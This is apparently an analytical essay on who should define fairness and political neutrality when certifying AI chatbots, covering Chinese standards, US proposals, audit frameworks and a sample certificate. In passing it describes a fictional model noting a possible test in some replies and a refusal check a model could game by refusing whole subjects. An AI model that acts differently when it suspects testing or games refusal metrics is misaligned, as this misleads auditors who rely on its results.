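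The standard also limits refusals, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing every sensitive question. The company builds one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. In a random sample of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and no more than 5% of the second. The second set covers 13 subjects, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs".

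The company's control over the questions weakens this check. The standard requires only 20 questions on each subject. If a company included 20 history questions in a set of 500, its model could refuse all of them and still have an overall refusal rate of about 4%.

The tests also don't establish that the answers are true. Companies must bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", but the two may conflict. They must not train on information that Chinese law blocks, or on any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A model trained this way might repeat an official falsehood because it had never learned anything else.

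The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned these rules into a national standard, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass rate, and moves the instructions for building question banks into an appendix marked "for reference". Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

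Under the 2024 rules, a company could assess its own service or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance. In ISO/IEC's terms, such a report is a vendor's declaration, which a regulator uses to judge the service.

China's numerical requirements are much more precise than GSA's wording, but they only measure how often a model breaks the rules. Somebody still has to decide whether an answer "harms the image of the state". A company that interprets that phrase differently from the regulator could submit a passing score and still displease the regulator.

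### Senator Hawley's neutrality certificate

Section 230, a provision of US communications law, protects websites from most lawsuits over users' posts and over decisions to remove them. In June 2019 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced a bill to withdraw this protection from large platforms unless the FTC certified them as politically unbiased. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019), would have covered companies with more than 30 million monthly users in the United States, 300 million worldwide, or $500 million in annual revenue.

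A platform would have had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had not moderated content in a biased way during the previous two years. That is a higher standard than in most civil lawsuits, where a claim only has to be more likely true than false. The certificate would have lasted two years, and each renewal would have required the same proof.

Hawley's definition of bias covered both intent and effect. A platform would have failed if it designed its moderation to hurt a party, candidate or viewpoint, or if it "disproportionately" restricted or promoted one. A single employee's politically motivated decision could also have counted as bias, unless the company promptly disclosed it and disciplined the employee.

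The rule about effects has the same problem as the COMPAS dispute. Suppose each of two parties has supporters who together publish a million posts, and 2% of one side's posts and 1% of the other's are spam. A platform that removes all the spam and nothing else will delete 20,000 posts from the first side and 10,000 from the second. The FTC could call that disproportionate. The platform would then have to show that the removals were necessary for its business, that no alternative had a less lopsided effect, and that it did not intend to discriminate.

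To approve a certificate, the FTC would have needed one more vote than a majority of its commissioners, or four votes when all five seats are filled. No more than three commissioners may belong to one party, so no party could have reached four votes alone. But disagreement among commissioners could also lead to a platform losing its certificate. TechFreedom's *Hawley Proposes a Fairness Doctrine for the Internet*, a think tank statement, warned that any two commissioners could block a renewal. Requiring four votes to deny a certificate would have protected platforms much better.

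Vacancies would have made this worse. The FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, when it voted on its AI proposal in July 2026. Hawley's rule required a majority plus one, which would have been three votes, so no platform could have obtained a certificate.

The bill included some safeguards. The FTC would have had to decide within six months, publish dissenting opinions, and let people who said a platform had treated them unfairly take part in hearings. TechFreedom said the plan included external audits, but the bill doesn't mention any. It also doesn't specify a test or create an appeal procedure, although a company might have challenged a refusal under general administrative law.

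Reason's *Almost No One Digs Josh Hawley's Internet Censorship Proposal, Thank Goodness* reported that Republicans and Democrats criticized the bill. The bill had no co-sponsors and died in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act* (2019).

### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

In July, the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve "undisclosed ideological objectives". President Trump had ordered the statement in December 2025. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group, points out that his order gave the FTC no choice but to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

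The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains how the FTC applies this to AI. Companies have told users, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to achieve the users' goals accurately, so a company that secretly steers its model towards another goal misleads them. The FTC's example is a developer that distorts answers to factual questions to correct what it "believes are 'historical injustices'".

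Ordinary hallucinations would not violate Section 5, although a company could be liable for understating how often they happen. According to Spencer Fane (2026), another law firm, the FTC also has no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

A company could avoid liability by telling users about its model's aims. The disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service might not suffice. The further the model departs from users' expectations, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be. This makes the proposal far less restrictive than China's standards, because a developer could give its model any political slant that it openly advertised. Gab, for instance, would presumably face little risk of liability for its openly conservative chatbot, Arya.

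The FTC's main target among state laws is Colorado's. In May 2026 the state replaced its original AI act with a lighter law focused on disclosure, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

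The FTC still objects that an AI company could be liable for its customers' discrimination. Fear of liability might lead the company to alter its model's outputs without telling users, and the FTC says that complying with state law would be no defense. It considers Colorado's law "impliedly preempted", meaning overridden by federal law, to the extent the two conflict.

Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to rank rental applicants, and the developer has adjusted the model to reduce a racial gap in the rankings. Colorado might see this as preventing discrimination, and the FTC as hidden steering. Telling landlords about the adjustment might satisfy both. Arnold & Porter makes a similar point in general terms, and this possibility weakens the argument that federal law overrides Colorado's. But the FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs federal policy by encouraging changes that are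 hard to disclose fully.

The FTC also treats accuracy and equity as competing goals, though they don't always conflict. For example, correcting the health software that predicted costs instead of needs would have sent more help to Black patients and made the software more accurate at identifying who was sick.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would have limited legal force. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. The FTC would still have to bring a case against a company and prove deception.

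### Objections from left and right

Part of the FTC's case has support outside the agency. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues goals they wouldn't expect, but he argues that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual method of analysis. The think tank FDD also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

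Groups on the left object mainly to the effect on civil rights. The ACLU (2026) says the FTC wants to hold companies liable for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, argues that the FTC is not equipped to determine whether a model's answers are true.

Free-market groups also dislike state AI laws, but they disagree with the FTC's remedy. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) complains of a growing patchwork of state rules but also warns the FTC against "algorithmic speech policing". The libertarian Cato Institute takes a similar position in its public comment and prefers educating users to regulating accuracy. TechFreedom (2026) argues that Section 5 does not, by its own terms, override any state law.

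Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) raise a more technical objection in a joint comment. A model that has only learned to predict text is not much use as an assistant, so developers train it further by choosing which answers to reward. The FTC therefore has no "unaltered" version of a finished chatbot to compare it with. They argue that individual factual claims can be right or wrong, but that calling a chatbot as a whole accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

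This argument is persuasive for questions about values and for the FTC's phrase "best output". It is less persuasive when a company deliberately misstates a fact. If a vendor secretly told its chatbot to understate the unemployment rate, investigators could check this without a theory of neutrality by comparing the answers with the official figure and reading the instruction.

The joint comment also points out that the FTC's warnings, on topics such as "historical injustices" and "so-called 'equity'", concern one side of a political debate. A future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. Conservatives who trust the current commissioners therefore also have reason to worry about the precedent.

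### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment stops the US government from suppressing speech because of its viewpoint, but it doesn't require private companies to be neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. It also said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that a developer's choices about how to train a model deserve the same protection. The case concerned social media feeds, so the decision does not settle how far that protection extends to text a model generates.

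Misleading advertising gets no such protection, and Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue that it wants to police only that. This argument works well for specific claims. If a vendor advertised an invented even-handedness score of 97%, the FTC could act without deciding what neutrality means. The argument is weaker when the supposed promise is only implied, because officials first have to decide what the company promised and then which answers broke the promise.

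Hawley's certificate would probably have faced a harder challenge, since the FTC would have judged each platform's editorial choices directly. Supporters could have argued that legal immunity is a benefit the government may attach conditions to. But a condition that penalizes protected speech can still violate the Constitution, and losing immunity would have been a severe penalty for a company that publishes billions of posts.

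### NewsGuard and Anthropic

Officials can also pressure a private rater. NewsGuard scores news sites on practices such as correcting errors, and advertisers use the scores to decide where to place ads. Some conservatives say NewsGuard is biased against right-leaning sites. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from the company. The agency also approved a merger of two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that NewsGuard says prevent the merged firm from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, alleging that the agency was punishing it for protected speech. If NewsGuard's account is right, a government can influence private certification without writing a definition, by making it harder for customers to use one certifier.

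In a contract dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department responded in early 2026 by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defense work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also said that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic.

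The first court rulings differed. On March 26, 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it reviewed the case. Neither court made a final decision on whether the government's actions were lawful.

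Members of both parties have objected to this kind of pressure. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act in 2026 to limit government coercion of online speech. The trade group NetChoice says the bill would also protect AI developers.

### Warning signs

These cases suggest five features of a scheme that an outsider can check before anyone has abused it.

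| Warning sign | China's standards | Hawley's bill | FTC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague criteria | "Harms the image of the state" | "Disproportionately" restricts a viewpoint | "Ideological objectives" |
| Secret tests | Published method, but each company writes its own questions | No test specified | No test specified |
| One appointing authority | The state controls both the standard and the regulator | The president nominates commissioners, but approval takes four votes out of five | The president ordered the statement, and two commissioners from his party approved it |
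| No appeal | None in the 2024 standard | None in the bill | Companies can contest FTC cases in court |
| Large penalties | Trouble registering the service | Loss of legal immunity | Investigation and possible enforcement |

Somebody could test whether criteria are vague by giving two officials the same 100 answers and having each decide separately which ones break the rule. If they often disagree, a vendor can't know in advance what will pass. The test would be more revealing if the officials came from different political parties.

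Secrecy is harder to judge, because a fair scheme can keep its questions secret if it publishes the method beforehand and shows the vendor the failed answers afterwards. The public terms of GSA's clause guarantee neither.

Appointment rules leave a certifier open to political control if they let one person or party replace everyone who decides. Evans and colleagues fear that a political group could use such power to capture a certifier of truth by appointing sympathetic judges. Hawley's supermajority rule was a partial safeguard, but it assumed that both parties would have seats on the commission. An appeal helps only if it goes to a body that the same authority doesn't control, and if it can succeed before the penalty ruins the vendor.

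Vague criteria and large penalties are especially dangerous together. Suppose officials wrongly fail one acceptable model in 20, and failing costs the vendor $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, so the vendor has reason to spend almost that much making its model more agreeable to the officials, who might influence it without ever failing anyone. With a clear rule and an error rate of one in 1,000, the expected loss would be only $1 million.

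No single feature proves that a scheme is a tool of political control. Many ordinary safety rules carry large penalties, and China's scheme enforces a political doctrine even though it publishes its pass rates and is fairly transparent about its method. A sixth check would therefore be whether a model can pass while criticizing the people who run the scheme. Chinese models can do little of this, because "harming the image of the state" is one of the risks the test covers.

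### Vendors make political choices too

The definition is still political if vendors set it. A few companies decide how chatbots answer political questions for a very large number of people, and voters can't remove the executives who make those decisions. A government that declines to act accepts the companies' choices, including the left lean that most tests of chatbots' political direction find.

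A vendor's definition is still easier to avoid than a state's. Users who dislike OpenAI's idea of objectivity can try a model from Google or xAI, but a company can't escape a national rule by choosing another regulator. Switching helps less if only a few companies can build leading models and they all make similar choices. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that industry concentration is a real problem, and they want the FTC to address it by enforcing competition law.

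The FTC's emphasis on disclosure also has some merit, because users can choose between definitions only if they know what the definitions are. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* compares the proposal to earlier plans that would have let social media platforms set their own moderation rules if they published them and applied them consistently. Requiring companies to publish how they test for political bias, whatever the result, would inform users without requiring officials to decide which objectives are ideological.

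Governments also buy AI models and, like other customers, can choose which ones to buy. An agency that wants a chatbot to draft neutral public notices can reject one that inserts slogans. Even the joint comment concedes that the president's order on "woke AI" may be permissible for models the government buys for its own use.

That defense covers a refusal to buy, but not the use of a purchasing dispute to damage a vendor's sales to everyone else. The Defense Department could have ended its contract with Anthropic and hired a competitor whose terms it preferred. Hegseth went much further in his statement, telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military.

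## What should a certificate say, and who should choose the definition?

Vendors and governments both make political choices when they define neutrality or fairness, so a certificate has to identify whose definition it uses. A certifier's main options are to test the model against the vendor's stated definition, test it against a public standard, report scores under several rival definitions without a verdict, or certify only the vendor's processes.

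### Four designs

| Design | What it proves | How a vendor can game it | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's stated definition | The model does what the vendor claims, by the vendor's own measure | Claim very little, or pick a definition the model already meets | Vendors, and buyers who read the definition |
| Public standard | The model meets the same requirement as its competitors | Train for the test, or search for data that produces a pass | Regulators, and buyers comparing products |
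| Several scores, no verdict | How the model does under each definition on the list | Lobby over which definitions make the list, then advertise the best score | Buyers and users with different values |
| Vendor's process | The vendor followed certain procedures | Write procedures that have little effect on the product | Vendors, and customers who need to show they took care |

COMPAS would have passed under Northpointe's own definition of fairness and failed a public standard that required similar false positive rates. A report with several scores would have given both results and left the court to decide which mattered more, while a process certificate might have included neither.

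The first two designs already exist in security certification, as security targets and protection profiles. The usual example of the fourth is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organization manages AI. Saparning (2026) objects in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that a company can comply with ISO standards and still deploy a biased system, because certification checks whether the company followed the right procedures.

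Despite that limit, reviewing the development process can reveal problems that scores miss. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed the team behind a tool for tagging business documents. The team had not properly consulted the employees meant to use it, and one designer described "building something that no one was asking for". The company never deployed the tool, and an accuracy test would not have explained why.

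For a contested property, a process certificate can usefully supplement test results but is a poor substitute for them, because two vendors can follow the same careful procedure and settle on opposite definitions of fairness. A list of scores is more informative, but many buyers won't know how to use it. A reasonable compromise is a separate verdict for each named definition, with no overall verdict.

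### A one-page certificate

Such a certificate could look like the one below, for a fictional chatbot, Larkspur 4.2, from the vendor Tellwright. All names, dates and figures in it are invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Product | Larkspur 4.2, with the system prompt, web search and filters that customers had on November 2, 2026 |
| Use covered | Answering American library users' political questions and writing requests in English |
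| Not covered | Factual accuracy, other countries' politics, conversations of more than five turns |
| Definition 1, by Tellwright | Even-handedness: users on opposing sides get equally good help with matched requests. Limit: at least 90% of pairs |
| Result 1 | **Met.** 93% of 1,200 pairs on 200 topics, give or take 2 points. Of the 84 unequal pairs, 51 favored the left and 33 the right |
| Definition 2, by a panel of 60 library users | Balance: answers to open questions include the main arguments on each side. Limit: at most 10% one-sided answers |
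| Result 2 | **Not met.** 31% of 400 answers were one-sided, give or take 4.5 points. Of these 124 answers, 88 favored the left and 36 the right |
| Scoring | Another company's model graded every reply. Human raters from both parties graded 300 replies without seeing its grades, and agreed with it on 88% |
| Signs of a test | Larkspur mentioned a possible test in 9% of its replies. Leaving those out changed neither verdict |
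| Vendor's dissent | Tellwright argues that 60 of the 400 open questions have factual answers, and that Larkspur was right to give only one side in 50 of those cases |
| Auditor's reply | Without those 60 questions, 74 of 340 answers (22%) were one-sided, which is still over the limit |
| Independence | The certifier assigned the auditor and collected Tellwright's fee before testing began |
| Valid until | May 31, 2027, or until Tellwright changes the model, system prompt, search or filters |
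| Challenges | Anyone can send the certifier a conversation that seems to contradict a result. The certifier must reply publicly within 30 days. Appeals go to a board that neither the certifier nor Tellwright appoints |

A library that wants a model to help patrons write persuasive essays could rely on the first result, but one that expects patrons to ask about ballot measures should pay more attention to the second. This combination of results is realistic, since tests of GPT-5.5 produced a similar pattern.

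The first verdict is fairly secure because even the low end of the margin of error, 91%, is above the 90% limit. If Larkspur had scored 91%, its true rate could have been below the limit, and the certifier should have written "undecided" and tested more topics.

Several of the entries follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that every audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. A new system prompt, a looser filter or a different search tool can alter a product's behavior even if the model stays the same. The paper also warns against "portfolio blindness", which means auditing a company's best-behaved product and treating it as typical. The certificate therefore covers only Larkspur 4.2, not Tellwright's other models.

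Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. Tellwright's dissent is instead about which questions the definition should cover. Printing it beside the result lets readers judge it. Tellwright has a point, but accepting it would not change the verdict.

### Who could choose the definition

Legislatures have the authority to enforce a definition, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. New York's choice of the impact ratio made audits from different companies comparable, despite the law's other faults. Lawmakers are best suited to define a standard where the law already forbids the harm, as with discrimination in hiring. They are much less suited to define political neutrality, because chatbots describe those same lawmakers to voters, and a neutrality law can easily show the warning signs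 of political control.

Standards bodies are good at turning a requirement into a test. Common Criteria's protection profiles show that experts from several countries can write detailed requirements and revise them. The Business Software Alliance (2026) argues that international standards bodies bring together technical experts and interested parties from many countries. Companies like Microsoft and OpenAI, which are both members of the alliance, can afford to send staff to years of meetings, but job applicants and criminal defendants usually can't. ISO/IEC also left the hardest choice, which fairness metric to use, to the readers of its report on bias.

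Citizens' panels could represent the people who live with the results. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, made up of 99 randomly selected members and a chair, heard from experts and campaigners and in 2017 recommended replacing the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. About two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. This is good evidence that ordinary people can work through a contested question and reach a conclusion the wider public accepts, but weaker evidence that they could specify a statistical test.

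In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on a standard test of social stereotypes, and did about as well at language and mathematics. But the organizers left out proposals that divided the participants, so the exercise was better at finding common ground than at settling disputes over contested definitions.

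Fourth, the auditor and the vendor could agree on the test before either sees a result. Scientists call this adversarial collaboration. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Kahneman had published conflicting findings on whether happiness stops rising above a certain income. They reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as a go-between, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). Happiness kept rising with income for most people but leveled off among the least happy. They also concluded that Kahneman's earlier questions measured unhappiness better than happiness, so part of the dispute had been about construct validity.

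The method works less well when the two sides disagree about more than measurement. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested two theories of consciousness against predictions that supporters of each had accepted in advance. The results contradicted parts of both theories, and the two sides continued to disagree.

Auditors and vendors would benefit most from having to record, before testing, what makes two requests match, how to score a refusal, who grades, and which result each of them would accept as a failure. In the earlier example of 500 matched pairs, they would have discovered, before either had a result to defend, that they planned to count different things. The vendor should still not see the test questions, and Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors be free to choose metrics instead of only checking the vendor's.

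An agreement between the auditor and vendor still excludes everybody else, and the two may easily agree on an undemanding test if the vendor pays the auditor. It therefore makes sense for the vendor to state its own definition, for a legislature or a panel of affected people to choose at least one rival definition, and for a standards body to turn them all into procedures. The auditor and vendor then settle the remaining details in advance. This process would be too slow to repeat for every new model, but the same definitions could apply to a whole class of uses, such as hiring or public information.

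### AVERI's assurance levels

None of the main 2026 proposals for outside assurance divides the work this way. The most detailed comes from Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. In January he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes external audits of leading models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he wrote with researchers from more than two dozen organizations, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels".

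| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | Rough cost | Forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of a model and a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews, the model without its safeguards | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
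| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The level indicates how much the auditor had to rely on the company's word. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says and can find only glaring problems. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and could notice if the company had published only the favorable results. At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be lying. A high level doesn't imply a good result, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

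Brundage and colleagues count a METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits. METR's later assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up came closer to level 2, because it took months and drew on internal data and staff interviews. However, METR did not test the company's unreleased models itself.

The framework covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but it doesn't list fairness or political neutrality. Its levels could still be useful for assessing those, and Brundage and colleagues accept that someone could adopt their approach with a different scope. But more assurance would not end the disagreement between Tellwright and the library users. A level 4 audit would make everyone more certain that 31% of Larkspur's answers were one-sided, but Tellwright could still argue that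 some questions deserve a one-sided answer.

### California's law on verifiers

Several states have considered laws on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The most important is California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026. Legislators changed their minds about who would set the requirements.

The first version of California's SB 813 would have had the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify models against those bodies' own requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A later version would have had a state commission write both minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

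The final text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for recognizing verifiers. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. No company has to hire a verifier, and the state must disclose that it does not endorse any model. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

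The law doesn't mention fairness or neutrality. However, its definition of an audit includes checks on the controls needed to comply with state law, which could cover discrimination. If so, the agency could recognize one verifier that requires equal selection rates and another that requires equal error rates, and a vendor could hire whichever suited its model. Verifiers must send the state a yearly summary of their standards and methods, which would at least reveal the difference. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it consults consumer, labor and civil society groups only "as appropriate".

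The Business Software Alliance opposed the bill and pointed out that nobody had specified who identifies the standards that count in court, or how. The final text doesn't specify this either. The alliance also warned that customers would treat state recognition as a mark of quality even if verifiers' competence varied widely. Both criticisms are sound, although the alliance's members would prefer not to face outside audits.

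Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state before they sell such audits (CalMatters). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

Other proposals give governments more control over the standard. Fathom, an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 813, reports that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in which verifiers check products against safety standards set by the state. The Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study of the idea, and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers. According to Fathom, the FRONTIER Act in Congress would set a single public standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and let licensed verifiers compete over how to test for it.

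That arrangement works better for catastrophic risks than for contested properties such as fairness. Nearly everybody wants to prevent a catastrophe, so verifiers would compete mainly over how to measure the risk. If Congress required "adequate fairness", verifiers would also compete over what fairness means, and vendors would choose which verifier to use.

### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more general assessment procedure. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from company leaders to the communities a system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading". Every item gets one grade for process and another for outcome. The overall verdict is one of four: not enough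 access to judge, below baseline expectations, adequate, or in line with best practice.

Assessors ask developers how the model performs for different groups, how they chose their metrics, and why they measure performance that way. These questions are a good way to reveal an unstated definition. But they do not settle which definition to use, so two vendors could both get high marks for careful arguments, one for equal predictive values and the other for equal error rates.

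The evidence that the procedure works is still thin. Kim and colleagues tried it on the document-tagging tool and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing a total of 11 people. They collected no outcome data and interviewed nobody from the communities affected. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but one thought the procedure less applicable to general-purpose AI, which would include chatbots. Another could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Such reluctance is a problem for any voluntary scheme, including California's now that legislators have removed the legal protection for certified models.

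### Buyers want a yes or no

A small business that needs a hiring tool does not want to study rival theories of fairness. Saparning argues that regulators, insurers and buyers need to know whether a particular system may operate in a particular place. His proposed certificate scores a system on five dimensions and normally approves it only if every score reaches its threshold. The certificate has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it.

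Requiring every score to pass is much safer than averaging the scores. A system that scores 95, 92 and 44 averages 77, so it would pass a minimum average of 75 despite the 44. But somebody still has to choose the dimensions and thresholds, and Saparning leaves the thresholds to each jurisdiction's policy.

Separate verdicts can give buyers a simple answer without a single official definition. Larkspur would fail if a city required its libraries' chatbots to meet Definition 2, but it would pass if a debating club required Definition 1. Buyers who don't have time to choose a definition could follow a recommendation from a trade association, a union or a consumer group, and people could criticize that recommendation in a way they can't criticize an unexplained seal.

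### Vendors will choose lenient certifiers

Better evidence supports this objection. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which, for some factories, researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

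Under SB 813, a verifier can't accept a fee that depends on the result, but the company under assessment can still choose and pay the verifier. Brundage and colleagues note that even an auditor with a fixed fee may worry about losing future work or access. They recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between vendors and auditors, and limits on how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client. In financial auditing, that limit is sometimes 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet when there are only a few leading AI companies. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying auditors.

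Rechecking would be harder for neutrality than for pollution, because two neutrality auditors can honestly disagree. If two inspectors get different readings from the same chimney, one of them has probably made a mistake or lied. A second neutrality auditor can expose leniency only if the certificate specifies the definition, the questions and the grading closely enough to repeat the test.

### Several scores can hide a failure

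A vendor with nine good results and one bad one can print the bad one last, in small type. The certifier can prevent this by setting the layout so that failures come first, and by forbidding the vendor to advertise one result without the others. Tellwright could then advertise its 93% only alongside the 31%.

Broad categories can also hide failures. Saparning puts discrimination in the same dimension as labor displacement and geopolitical effects, so a system that discriminates could still get an acceptable score on that dimension. Kim and colleagues give all their subcategories equal weight, so data storage arrangements count as much as legal and ethical compliance. A certificate should give fairness its own entry, with separate figures for each group the system affects.

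The most serious omission would be leaving a definition off the list entirely. If Tellwright had chosen both definitions, it would have had no reason to include the one that Larkspur failed. The vendor should therefore be able to add definitions to the certificate but not remove any, and people outside the company need a way to propose new ones when the certificate comes up for renewal.
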